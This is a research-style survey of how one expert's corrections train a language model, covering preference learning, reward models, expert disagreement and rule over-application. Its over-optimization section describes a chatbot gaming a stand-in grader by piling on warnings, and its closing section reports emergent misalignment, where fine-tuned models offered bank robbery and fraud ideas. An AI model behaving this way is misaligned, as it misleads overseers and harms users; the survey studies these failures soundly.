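A model can become less accurate when it is given an expert's own description of what she is looking for, even though just asking her seems easier. Lin's team used a questionnaire to ask nine experts about their backgrounds, scoring criteria and reasons for scoring a few examples. Compared with including only the background, adding the stated criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine. The average loss was 3.2 points and the largest was 13.3. Adding the reasons as well increased the average loss to 5.1 points.

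The team suggests that experts can't put everything they know into words. The neonatal nurses who recognised infections early couldn't at first either. The experts also filled in the questionnaire after scoring, so they may have described views they formed later, or a tidier version of what they did. Another possible explanation is that editing, which was designed for short facts, handles a page of scoring rules badly.

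Written rules can help when they come from difficult cases. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) worked with two education experts who were classifying what tutors say to students into 29 types. The experts had written a first set of rules and then spent six months improving it. Six language models applied different versions of the rules, and the team compared the models' labels with those the experts had agreed on.

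| Rules the models followed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Experts' first version | 53.4% |
| Model-written revisions, checked and edited by the experts | 52.0–53.7% |
| Experts' own version after six months | 57.8% |
| Model-written, from the experts' answers to questions about the rules | 55.2–60.5% |
| Model-written, from hard cases the experts labelled and explained | 64.9% |

For the last version, each expert spent about three hours on 60 cases on which the models had disagreed. Both experts had six months of practice by then, so three hours from a newcomer would probably help less. The labels also reflect a standard the two experts had negotiated, which may be easier to put into words than one person's. But the experts' explanations clearly helped here, so the losses in the nine-expert study don't show that explanations are useless. An expert who has to decide a hard case and justify the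 decision probably reveals more of her standard than one who describes it in general terms.

### Turning one person's feedback into visible rules

*CALICO* (Yuan, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does something similar for an individual coder, a person who labels text according to a written codebook. The coder reviews a model's labels and comments on what is wrong with them. The software condenses the comments into general guidance, such as where the boundary between two labels lies, and shows the coder how it would change the model's instructions. It saves the change only if the coder approves. If the physician used a tool like this and saw the rule "mark down answers that don't mention a cardiologist", she could delete it.

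The experiment tested a related feature that derives rules from a coder's existing labels, so it doesn't show how well live comments work. Two coders had labelled messages to AI companions by how much the writers disclosed about themselves. For each coder, the software looked for the model's errors on 15 percent of the messages, wrote rules to prevent them, and used another 42 percent to choose between versions. On the remaining messages, the model's average agreement with Coder A rose from 58.5 to 71.5 percent, and with Coder B from 56.1 to 63.5 percent.

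The coders disagreed most about how intimate a message was, giving the same label only 34.8 percent of the time. On this question, the instructions tuned to Coder A matched A on 75.2 percent of messages but B on only 41.0 percent. Those tuned to B matched B on 71.4 percent and A on 51.4 percent. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 35 test messages, but the software evidently learned each coder's own reading of the codebook, not just a clearer version of it. The tuned instructions could record a coder's personal quirks as easily as sound distinctions.

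Yuan and colleagues also repeated the intimacy test for Coder A with other models. An 8-billion-weight model improved from 37.1 to 57.9 percent, and GPT-5.5 from 45.3 to 78.3 percent. The larger model also started well below A's standard, but the rules helped it much more. The low accuracies in the nine-expert study may be partly due to the small model it used.

### Learning from a few demonstrations

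Some of what an expert wants is easier to show than to score. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduced DITTO, a method that needs fewer than ten demonstrations from one person.

1. The person writes a few texts, or edits a model's drafts until she is happy with them.
2. The developer briefly fine-tunes the model on these texts.
3. The model writes several new drafts in response to the same prompts. DITTO treats the person's text as better than every draft, so seven demonstrations and ten drafts of each produce 70 preference pairs without anyone comparing anything.
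4. Direct preference optimization trains the model on the pairs, making the person's text more likely relative to the drafts.
5. The updated model writes new drafts, and the process repeats.

Most of the training pairs compare a demonstration with a recent draft. A fifth use older drafts instead, and a tenth compare a newer draft with an older one, on the assumption that the model has improved. DITTO's win rate against other methods fell from 70 to 57 percent when the team generated all the drafts at the start instead of throughout training.

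The main test used seven texts from each of 20 authors of emails, blog posts and news articles. GPT-4 judged which of two generated texts was more like the author's own writing. DITTO won 77 percent of its comparisons, while ordinary fine-tuning won 65 percent and GPT-4 with the same seven texts in its prompt won 59 percent. In a second test, 16 people each supplied four emails and then chose between new ones without knowing which method had produced them. DITTO won 69 percent. Prompts that the participants had written and refined themselves won only 47 percent, which suggests that they showed what they wanted better than they described it, even though many were doctoral students used to prompting models.

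The benefit of extra demonstrations soon shrank. Going from one demonstration to three improved the win rate by about 12 percent, and going to seven brought the total improvement to only 15 percent. The team also compared four demonstrations with 500 choices between pairs of drafts, and the demonstrations did better. However, the only participant in that comparison was one of the researchers.

DITTO's assumption that the person's text is always best is reasonable for email style, because only the writer can judge what sounds like her, but it is much riskier in medicine. If the physician's demonstration in early 2025 told the heart patient that his beta-blocker would protect him, DITTO would have trained the model to avoid any draft that questioned the benefit, even one closer to what the trials found. As a side effect, some models trained on a person's writing also began responding that they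 couldn't write code.

### Over-optimization

With thousands of corrections, a developer can train a reward model to grade answers in the physician's place, as many as training requires. This risks over-optimization, in which training keeps raising the reward model's scores after the physician's own opinion of the answers has started to fall.

Suppose the physician gives an answer 4 points if it has no safety warning, 6 if it has one and 8 if it has two. A stand-in trained on these scores could learn that each warning adds two points. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to write answers that the stand-in scores highly, so the chatbot starts writing answers with six warnings. The stand-in gives these answers 16 points, but the physician would find them unreadable. Her corrections contained no mistakes, and the stand-in matched her scores on every answer it was trained on. It was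 wrong only about the new answers that reinforcement learning produced.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested a remedy in which the developer trains the model against the stand-in and stops when the expert's scores begin to fall. The expert then critiques a fresh batch of outputs, the developer updates the stand-in with the critiques, and training resumes. Stopping in time matters because Ye and Benton found the damage hard to reverse. In some versions, they checked for falling scores every 50 training steps, using about 100 new expert judgments each time. In others, they updated the stand-in on a fixed schedule.

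They tried this on a small model, Qwen3-8B, which wrote short stories, and a larger one, Claude Haiku 4.5, which planned experiments for AI safety research. In each case the stand-in was the same kind of model as the writer. For comparison, they trained both models directly on the expert's scores. This took on the order of 100,000 judgments and raised the average score by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans. The table shows how much of that improvement each method that used fewer judgments achieved.

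| How the stand-in learned from the expert | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| It didn't; it only received the expert's grading instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Grading rules in its prompt, updated each round | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer judgments | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on the expert's critiques, repeated each round | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

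Updating the rules in the prompt helped the small model but not the larger one, which did slightly better with the original instructions. Fine-tuning worked for both if the stand-in learned from written critiques. In the story task, a stand-in trained only on the expert's scores became a bad guide within 200 steps of every update, while one trained only on the critiques did as well as one trained on both. A physician who explains her corrections may therefore give the developer much more durable information than one who only scores.

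The new critiques also had to be about new outputs. When Ye and Benton restarted the story training from the beginning, stand-ins from the second and third rounds led to the full improvement, but the stand-in from the first round, whose training covered only the original model's stories, did not. Five thousand corrections to the chatbot's old answers may similarly be a poor guide for judging the answers it writes after training.

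These results are less encouraging than they first appear for a developer with one human expert. The "expert" was itself a language model, Claude Opus 4.1 for stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for plans. Its scores varied by 4 or 5 points when it graded the same story again, but it followed one fixed set of written instructions, and its standard couldn't change over months as a person's might. Even the fine-tuning runs that used the fewest judgments started with 3,000 and added 1,500 in each later round. A physician who spent ten minutes on each judgment would need 500 hours for the first batch. Starting with far fewer would be risky, because fine-tuning the story stand-in on a small number of critiques initially reduced its agreement with the expert.

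### Measuring fidelity when the expert changes her mind

About three months after the original scoring, Lin's team asked experts to score some of the business proposals again. Only 37.5 percent of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5 percent rose and 25 percent fell by one point. The paper doesn't give the number of cases, but all three figures are multiples of one eighth, so there may have been as few as eight. With eight cases, the 95 percent interval for the share of unchanged scores would run from 9 to 76 percent.

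The team describes this as experts' judgments shifting over time. Occasion noise would explain it just as well, because most of the changes should have been upward if the experts had become more generous, and the rises only slightly outnumber the falls. A developer should average out noise but replace old corrections if the physician's standard has really moved.

Either way, the model can't be expected to match her every time. Suppose that whenever she scores a certain answer, she gives it a 3 half the time, a 2 a quarter of the time and a 4 a quarter of the time. Two of her own scores will match with probability 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.375. A model that always gives the answer a 3 will match her half the time, which is the best that any model can do. In general, if her standard hasn't moved and her slips are independent,

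self-agreement ≤ best possible accuracy ≤ √self-agreement

A model matches her most often by giving each case her most common score for it. If that score has probability *p*, the model's agreement with her is *p*. She gives that score twice in a row with probability *p*², so her self-agreement is at least *p*². It is also at most *p*, because none of her other scores is more likely. With self-agreement of 37.5 percent, the highest agreement a model can reach is between 37.5 and 61 percent. If the re-scored proposals were typical, the 33 percent that fine-tuning achieved in the nine-expert study is closer to that limit than it looks.

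A model can learn to agree with one expert more often than another expert does. With instructions tuned to Coder A, the model matched A more than twice as often as Coder B did. *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026), however, argues that a model can't be expected to agree with one expert more than experts agree with each other. It reports that pairs of experts who rated the novelty of research ideas from 1 to 10 gave the same score 19.6 percent of the time and came within a point 49.1 percent of the time. Agreement between experts may limit a model that knows nothing about the expert, but it is the wrong limit for a model tuned to that expert.

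A developer can measure the physician's consistency by having her judge a hundred new answers, then judge them again a month later without seeing her earlier verdicts. The developer should compare the model's agreement with each set to the physician's agreement with herself, and to the result of always giving her most common verdict. If the developer uses correlations instead, the model's ceiling is the square root of the correlation between the physician's two sets of scores. In the earlier example the ceiling was 0.8, so a model that reaches 0.6 has achieved 75 percent of what is possible. For edits, exact matches are meaningless, so the physician can instead choose between her old edits and the model's versions without knowing which are hers. If she picks her own about half the time, the model has learned to edit to her satisfaction. The test answers should come from the chatbot after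 training, because a stand-in is most likely to be wrong about those.

The evidence supports only part of premise 3. A few corrections can teach a model an expert's manner and which scores she tends to give. With dozens or hundreds of labels, plus rules she can read, a capable model can also learn how she draws a particular distinction. None of these studies shows a model learning a human expert's whole standard from a handful of corrections, and stating the standard in general terms doesn't reliably teach the model the rest. None of them compared a model's answers with an expert's second verdicts on the same cases either, so we can't tell from them how many of her slips the model learned along with her standard.

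## Whether a model trained on one expert satisfies other experts

Even if training recovered the physician's standard exactly, her colleagues might object to the chatbot's answers. Premise 4 of the argument for relying on her requires that they accept those answers. Researchers can test this premise by training a separate model on each of several experts and comparing the models on new cases.

### Eleven consultants and eleven classifiers

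Sylolypavan and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the ratings of each of eleven intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital. The consultants all rated the same 60 hourly patient records from A, for a fairly stable patient, to E, for one with severe cardiovascular instability. Each record listed the patient's adrenaline and noradrenaline doses, blood pressure, heart rate, and the oxygen levels in the air they breathed and in their blood. The classifiers were mainly random forests, which take a vote among many decision trees.

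All eleven classifiers then rated 2,600 records from a hospital in Bern, Switzerland. Half came from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the last hour before a patient died there. Kappa between pairs of classifiers averaged 0.255 and ranged from −0.01, about the agreement expected by chance, to 0.48.

Careless rating can't explain all of the disagreement between consultants. Consultants 2 and 8 both rated consistently enough for a classifier to predict their ratings of held-out records well. But Consultant 2 gave the middle rating, C, to 2 of the 60 records, while Consultant 8 gave it to 22. Their classifiers differed in the same direction, giving a C to 1.4 and 12.5 percent of the Bern records respectively, and the agreement between them had a kappa of only 0.27.

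Training on only 60 examples probably exaggerates the disagreement, though. Consultant 8 rated just one record E, so the classifier trained on those ratings had a single example of a patient in the worst condition. The team didn't train two classifiers on different records rated by the same consultant, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the consultants and how much from the small training set.

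### The "super expert" and the vote

When doctors disagree about a label, a common solution is to defer to the most senior. Sylolypavan and colleagues wanted to know whether such a "super expert" existed among the eleven consultants, but the data were anonymous, so they didn't know who was senior. Instead, they compared how well each classifier predicted its own consultant's ratings with how well it predicted the Bern patients' outcomes. They reasoned that if some consultants were better than others, the same classifiers should do well at both. The correlation between the two was 0.51. With five hours of data per patient, it was 0.64 under one way of converting ratings into outcomes and −0.51 under another. They concluded that there may not always be a super expert.

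The test is too weak to show whether the most senior consultant was the best of the eleven. With eleven classifiers, a correlation of 0.51 has a 95 percent interval from about −0.13 to 0.85. Also, a classifier's success at predicting a consultant's ratings shows only that the consultant followed a consistent and fairly simple rule, and such a rule can be wrong.

The team also trained a classifier on the majority vote of all eleven consultants, which scored 0.254 on the Bern patients. A vote of only the consultants whose ratings were easy to predict scored 0.438, better than almost every individual classifier. The team recommends checking how easy each expert's ratings are to predict before combining them.

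That advice is reasonable, but the scoring gives it little support. The score is effectively the share of patients classified correctly, where "correct" means an A for a patient who left alive and an E for one who died. A program that rated every patient A would have scored 0.50, beating both votes. The consultants had rated how ill patients were, and many patients who deserve an E don't die within the hour. Scoring these ratings as predictions favors anyone who often gives A's or E's. The classifiers for two of the three most predictable consultants also correctly identified the most patients who left alive, so the smaller vote may have won because its members gave more A's. When the team also counted more moderate ratings as predictions, every classifier did better and the smaller vote's lead nearly disappeared.

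### How much depends on which expert

Studies of medical images provide more labels per expert. In *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Evaluate Performance of a Classifier* (2019), Nir, Karimi and colleagues had six pathologists grade prostate tissue from 231 patients as benign or as one of three grades of cancer. They trained one neural network on each pathologist's labels and a seventh on the majority vote, then compared all seven networks with each pathologist on patients left out of training. The table shows weighted kappa, which penalises large differences in grade more than small ones.

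| Pathologist | Own network, with this pathologist | Own network, with the other five (average) | Majority-vote network, with this pathologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.59 |

On average, a network trained on one pathologist had a kappa of 0.57 with that pathologist and 0.48 with the others. Training on Pathologist 3 alone gave an overall kappa of 0.58, almost as high as the 0.60 from training on all six, but training on Pathologist 1 alone gave only 0.38. A developer who had hired only one pathologist would have needed labels from the others to find out whether the network did well or badly overall.

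The network trained on the vote also matched four of the six pathologists better than the networks trained on their own labels did. For three of them the difference in kappa was only 0.01 or 0.02. For Pathologist 6 it was 0.12, and the networks trained on Pathologists 3, 4 and 5 also matched Pathologist 6 better than Pathologist 6's own network did, with kappas of 0.50 to 0.57. Two of the six pathologists had labelled only 191 and 92 of the 333 tissue samples, so their networks had less training data.

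Wong, Tang and colleagues (2022) report a similar result in *Deep learning from multiple experts improves identification of amyloid neuropathologies*. Five neuropathologists labelled 20,099 images of amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. They looked for diffuse plaques, plaques with a dense core, and deposits in blood vessel walls. The team trained networks on each expert's labels and on several kinds of consensus label. The best consensus label overall counted a deposit as present if at least two experts had marked it.

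The team says that consensus models beat models trained on one expert, even on that expert's own labels. In the first phase of the study, however, the team scored each individual model against all five experts and averaged the results, so most of each model's score depended on experts it hadn't been trained on. Six months later, each expert labelled another 10,511 images, most of them from new patients. The team then made a fairer comparison, testing each expert's own model and the consensus model against that expert's new labels. The consensus model still did better on average, except on cored plaques, where the individual models were slightly ahead on one of the two measures.

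Cored plaques were also the type the experts agreed on least. Of the images that at least one expert marked as cored, 11 percent were marked by all five and 44 percent by only one. Each expert gave repeated images the same label more than 90 percent of the time, so slips probably explain only part of the disagreement.

Training another model on the same expert doesn't remove her habits. Segebarth, Griebel and colleagues (2020), in *On the objectivity, reliability, and validity of deep learning enabled bioimage analyses*, asked five experts to mark cell nuclei containing cFOS, a protein linked to recent activity in neurons, in images of mouse brains. They trained four networks on each expert's marks and used all twenty to study how learning about a place changes the brain. In one brain region, every network trained on the experts' consensus marks detected significantly brighter nuclei after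 learning, but none of the four trained on Expert 1's marks did. There was no independent record of which nuclei should have been marked, so this shows only that Expert 1's networks differed from the consensus, not that they were wrong.

None of the twenty single-expert networks matched the majority result on all 30 comparisons between groups of mice, but the majority result of the twenty matched that of the consensus networks every time. A developer could therefore train a separate model on each expert's labels and use the models' majority result, instead of getting the experts to agree on labels first.

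### Why a panel can predict an expert better than she can

A model can learn more about an expert from other people's labels than from her own. Suppose each expert's score for an answer has three parts: a standard that the whole profession shares, a personal pattern with variance *P*, and occasion noise with variance *E*. A developer fits a formula with *k* weights to *n* of one expert's scores, where *n* is much larger than *k*. Because of the noise, the formula misses her own standard (the shared standard plus her personal pattern) by a squared error of about *kE*/*n*.

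Suppose *m* experts, including her, score the same answers and the developer fits the formula to their average. The noise shrinks to 1/*m* of what it was, but the average differs from her standard by (1 − 1/*m*)*P*. The table compares the two approaches using invented numbers, with *k* = 100, *E* = 0.5, *n* = 500 and a panel of five. The last column shows the error against the standard of a colleague outside the panel.

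| Personal variance *P* | Formula fitted to | Error against her | Error against a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Her scores | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | Five experts' average | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | Her scores | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | Five experts' average | 0.22 | 0.32 |

When experts differ little, the panel predicts even her own standard better, because cleaner data matter more than her personal pattern. When experts differ a lot, her own scores predict her better. Setting the two errors equal gives the number of scores at which her own data overtake the panel's:

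*n* = *kE*/*P*

This is 1,000 scores when *P* is 0.05 and 200 when *P* is 0.25, whatever the size of the panel. The amyloid results fit this pattern. Deposits in vessel walls appeared in only about 2 percent of the images, so each expert's model had few examples to learn from, and the consensus model had its largest lead on these deposits. Individual models did best on cored plaques, where the experts' standards differed most.

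The last column matters more for premise 4. The error of her formula against a colleague is 2*P* + *kE*/*n*, because his pattern and hers each differ from the shared standard. Scoring more answers reduces only the second term, so with *P* at 0.25 the error cannot fall below 0.50 however many she scores. A panel of five can bring it down to 0.30.

The comparison gives the five experts an advantage, because each scores all 500 answers and together they supply five times as many scores as one expert. The panels in the three imaging studies had the same kind of advantage. But if the developer divided the 500 answers among the five experts at random, the error against a colleague would be about 0.44, still lower than the 0.60 from one expert who scored them all. A developer with a fixed budget who wants other experts to accept the result will therefore usually do better to buy a few corrections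 from each of several experts than to buy them all from one.

A panel can't correct an error that all its experts share. Adding four physicians in 2024 would have made the chatbot's advice on beta-blockers more acceptable to the profession without making it more accurate.

### When labelers are alike

Language models can also learn their annotators' habits. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) examined datasets in which a few paid workers had written many of the examples. Models did better when the input included the writer's identity, and often did worse on examples from people who hadn't contributed to the training data. A model trained on the physician's edits could learn how she writes and score well on her other edits for that reason alone.

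*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, reports a more reassuring result. OpenAI divided its labelers into five groups, trained a reward model on the choices of four groups, and tested it on the fifth. The reward model predicted 72.4 percent of choices by labelers in its training data and 69.6 percent of choices by the others. (The paper's appendix seems to give the two figures in the reverse order, which would mean the model predicted new labelers' choices better.) Guessing would get half of the choices right, so the model kept almost nine-tenths of its advantage over chance on new labelers.

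This is weak evidence for a developer with one physician. The reward model had learned from four groups of people, which would have averaged out much of what was peculiar to any one person. The fifth group came from the same pool, which OpenAI had screened partly for agreement with its own researchers. Such screening tends to remove people who would apply a different standard.

Testing a reward model on experts left out of its training can miss disagreements like the one among the three psychiatrists who judged mental health answers by incompatible approaches. If a developer hired twenty psychiatrists who all insisted on disclaimers, a reward model trained on sixteen of them would predict the other four's judgments very well. But the developer would not learn how well the model predicts the judgments of psychiatrists who think a disclaimer can drive a patient away. To find out, the developer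 has to leave everyone from that school out of training and test the model on them.

### Weighting annotators and switching standards

Current methods can do better than a simple vote. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, describe a way to estimate each annotator's reliability during fine-tuning, without any correct answers to check against. If a task has *K* possible labels, the method treats the probability that annotator *i* gives a label as

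β*ᵢ* × (model's probability for that label) + (1 − β*ᵢ*)/*K*

where β*ᵢ* is the annotator's reliability. At 1, the annotator's labels follow the model's predictions, and at 0 they are random guesses. Training adjusts the reliabilities and the model together. Suppose there are four labels and an annotator picks one to which the model gives a probability of only 0.05. If the annotator's reliability is 0.9, the combined probability is 0.07. If it is 0.1, the combined probability is 0.23, so the label is less of a surprise and pushes the model about thirty times less strongly towards agreeing.

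In one test, 300 crowd workers judged whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks. Half were the workers who agreed most with the correct labels, and half were those who agreed least. A small model was 93.5 percent accurate when trained with REALM, 84.9 percent when trained on a majority vote, and 96.3 percent when trained on the correct labels. Across three datasets with similarly mixed workers, REALM beat the best alternative by an average of 2.9 points. REALM made almost no difference on a fourth dataset, where all the raters were trained and about equally good.

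REALM assumes that each question has one right answer, so it would treat a psychiatrist with a different but defensible standard as unreliable. It also depends on unreliable annotators making different mistakes. In its simulations of systematic error, each annotator's mistakes followed a separate rule. If most of the annotators shared a mistake, the method could easily rate the one who was right as unreliable. The experiments used models with at most 780 million weights and tasks with fixed labels, so they don't show whether the method would work for a physician's edits.

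The alternative is to keep the standards separate and have one model apply whichever is needed. Reward models aren't yet good at this, according to *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026). Its benchmark contains 1,097 tasks, each with four answers in different styles and requests that make one style the right choice. For example, one request is for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, while another is for an explanation suited to teenagers at a community workshop. The best of 24 reward models picked the matching answer 49 percent of the time, where guessing among the four would give 25 percent. The model that did best at choosing between two answers was right 70 percent of the time, but it ranked all four answers the same way across three wordings of a request only 58 percent of the time.

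AI systems wrote the benchmark's requests and answers, and its preferences concern style, so it doesn't measure whether a reward model can switch between two schools of psychiatry. Switching between schools is probably harder, because the schools differ less visibly in writing than formal and casual prose do. A developer who labels each correction with the approach behind it shouldn't assume that a reward model will apply the right approach on request.

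### When one expert's feedback carried over

Gordaliza, Müller and colleagues (2025) report the most favourable result for relying on a single expert, in *Fluid and White Matter Suppression contrasts MRI improves Deep Learning detection*. They trained networks to find small brain lesions in patients with multiple sclerosis, using one neurologist's marks on scans of 39 patients. They measured success by F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of lesions found. On 30 new patients, their best network had a median F1 of 0.615 against the same neurologist's marks and 0.667 against marks that two more experts had reviewed. The network therefore seemed to have found some lesions that the neurologist had missed.

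The reviewers had started from the first neurologist's marks and added to them, and the final joint review removed none, so the two sets were far from independent. Another network from the study had a better test. It scored only 0.531 against the neurologist whose labels it was trained on, but 0.754 against one of the reviewers on 94 other patients and 0.621 against a fourth expert on 41 patients from a different hospital. The patients differed, and these last two experts had worked from a single type of scan, which may have made their marks easier to match. Still, one neurologist's labels were clearly useful for predicting other experts' marks.

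All four experts followed published guidelines for marking these lesions, and when one overlooked a lesion, the others could still see it. The physician's corrections of wrong doses are similar, since any colleague can look up the dose. The amyloid experts also agreed fairly well on deposits in vessel walls, with a kappa of 0.76. Pathologist 3's labels, by contrast, carried over to the other pathologists because that pathologist's grading happened to be close to the centre of the group's. The physician's corrections on tone or on how strongly to warn a patient are not based on a guideline or a visible error, so they will carry over only if her taste happens to be typical.

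### A blind test with a few other experts

The quickest way to find out is to have a few other experts judge the answers without knowing where they came from. The developer could take 50 new questions and prepare three answers to each: the original chatbot's, the physician's edit of it, and the retrained chatbot's. Three other physicians would then see all 150 answers in random order and mark each as acceptable or not, with a reason. At two minutes per answer, this would take each of them five hours.

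Having the judges assess the physician's edits alongside the chatbot's answers helps show where a problem lies. If the judges accept her edits but reject the retrained chatbot's answers, training has failed to capture her standard, and more or better corrections from her may help. If they also reject her edits, more corrections from her will make the chatbot better at giving answers her colleagues don't want. If they like the original answers just as much, the corrections have achieved little that other experts value.

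The test questions must be new, not rewordings of those used in training. Nir and colleagues found that their network distinguished cancer from benign tissue with 97.8 percent accuracy when it had trained on other tissue from the same patients, but only 85.8 percent when the patients were new.

Some rejections are normal, because competent physicians also reject each other's answers. The developer can measure how often this happens by mixing in a few answers that another physician wrote. With 50 questions, even a large difference could be chance, such as a judge rejecting 20 percent of one version's answers and 35 percent of another's.

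The physician shouldn't choose the judges, and at least one of them should come from a school or hospital with a different approach. Even then, three judges can reveal a serious objection much more easily than they can rule one out. If all three accept the chatbot's general approach, the developer can be 95 percent sure only that at least 47 percent of such experts would. This assumes that the developer drew the judges at random and that every percentage was equally likely beforehand. The developer should also break the results down by type of correction, since the judges may accept nearly all of the physician's changes to doses but reject many of her changes to warnings. If so, it can train on the dose corrections and ask more physicians about the warnings.

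## Whether corrections hold on tasks nobody corrected

Other physicians can judge how the retrained chatbot answers new questions about medication. But people use a general model mostly for other tasks, and premise 5 of the argument for relying on one expert requires her corrections to hold on those tasks too.

Suppose the physician has corrected several hundred answers about heart drugs, each time to say that the patient should ask the prescriber before stopping. A woman then asks whether she can stop her epilepsy tablets, and the chatbot tells her to go ahead. The reason for the rule applies to her too, because stopping the tablets suddenly can cause seizures, but the chatbot has learned the rule only for heart drugs. We can call this failure to extend a correction to other cases where its reason applies under-application.

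In over-application, the chatbot follows the rule where it shouldn't. For example, a man whose face is swelling after his first blood-pressure pill needs an ambulance, but the chatbot tells him to ask his prescriber before skipping the next dose.

Training can also change behaviour that has nothing to do with the rule. After learning a person's writing style from a few demonstrations, some models began responding that they couldn't write code.

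Fixing one of these problems can easily worsen another, because a change that makes the model apply the rule to epilepsy tablets may also make it apply the rule in emergencies.

### Where the expert's own competence ends

A self-employed man asks whether he can stop his quarterly tax payments now that his income has fallen, and the retrained chatbot tells him to ask his accountant first. The chatbot has sensibly extended the rule from prescribers to accountants, but the physician can't tell whether this is good advice. The man may not have an accountant, and the answer may be simple enough for the chatbot to give him directly.

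Professionals are often skilled at some tasks in their own field and not at others, and tax is outside the physician's field. Her approval would show only that the chatbot follows her standard, and following it perfectly could still make the chatbot worse. Premise 5 requires that the chatbot apply her standard to new tasks and that the standard be good for those tasks. Experiments on transfer mostly test the first requirement.

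### A rule applied where it doesn't belong

In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) studied over-application using 100 one-sentence rules that should hold only in some contexts, such as not using emojis in emails to one's boss. They wrote half the rules and had GPT-4 write the rest. Their method, C3PO, turns a single rule into training data.

1. GPT-4 lists kinds of questions to which the rule could apply and writes examples of each.
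2. GPT-4 also writes near misses, which resemble those questions but fall outside the rule. If the rule is to answer Python coding questions with code alone, a near miss might ask whether Python is more popular than another language.
3. The developer adds unrelated questions from an existing collection.
4. The model answers every question. Where the rule applies, it also revises its answer to follow the rule.
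5. Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the revised answers more likely relative to the originals. At the same time, ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to keep giving its original answers to the near misses and the unrelated questions.

The total loss is

loss = DPO loss where the rule applies + λ₁ × loss on unrelated questions + λ₂ × loss on near misses

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly training resists changes elsewhere.

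The team tried this on a model with 7 billion weights and compared it with simpler methods. In the table, "gain" is how much better the new answers follow the rule than the old ones, on a scale from −1 to 1. "Spillover" is the average size of any change, in either direction, on questions the rule doesn't cover. The combined score is (gain + 1 − spillover) / 2.

| Method | Gain | Spillover | Combined |
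|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Rule in the prompt, and the model first reasons about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Fine-tuning on the revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| The same, plus original answers to other questions | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| DPO where the rule applies, with nothing to limit changes elsewhere | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

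An unchanged model would have a combined score of 0.50. DPO alone scored below that, and putting the rule in the prompt scored only slightly above it, even though the prompt included an instruction to apply the rule only where relevant. C3PO kept 83 percent of the prompt's gain with 30 percent of its spillover.

Today's much stronger models can probably judge better when a rule in the prompt applies. The near misses are still useful, though, because an expert who states a rule in one sentence rarely says where it stops applying. GPT-4 decided where each rule applied and also graded most of the results, so the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4 set the limits where the rule's author would have. The physician would think of the man with the swelling face, but a model might not, so writing twenty such near misses may be a better use of her afternoon than correcting another twenty answers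 about beta-blockers.

The expert will also have more than one rule. Stephan and colleagues trained a separate weight change for each of two rules, then added the changes together. In ten pairs, both rules held about as well as they had alone. They didn't test dozens of rules at once.

The spillover score measures only whether the model applies the rule where it shouldn't. If training on emojis had made the model dishonest about money, the score would not have shown it.

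### Wrong advice about cars and a plan to rob a bank

Training a model on one task can change how it behaves on others. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained security flaws, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, extended the experiment to advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to each. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and asked them 44 questions designed to bring out malicious or unethical replies.

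Training on wrong advice in any of the fields made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct advice didn't. When asked for ways to make money quickly, one model trained on wrong car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, perhaps partly because the obviously wrong ones led to more absurd replies, which the team didn't count as misaligned.

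Reinforcement learning had the same effect when a grader rewarded wrong answers. This is more surprising, because a reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already had some representation of bad behaviour, so training only had to make it more active.

To look for that representation, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into millions of features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. They compared the features before and after fine-tuning, took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, and tested the effect of strengthening or weakening each one. Ten strongly influenced misalignment, and the most influential was a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. On this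 account, a model could fit the training data either by learning thousands of separate wrong facts about cars or by becoming the kind of character who gives bad advice, and the second is easier to learn.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four other models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

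The persona account is the best explanation so far, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for such broad generalisation as contested. It also cites work in which measured misalignment changed substantially when different judges scored the same outputs. The damage is also uneven. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards.

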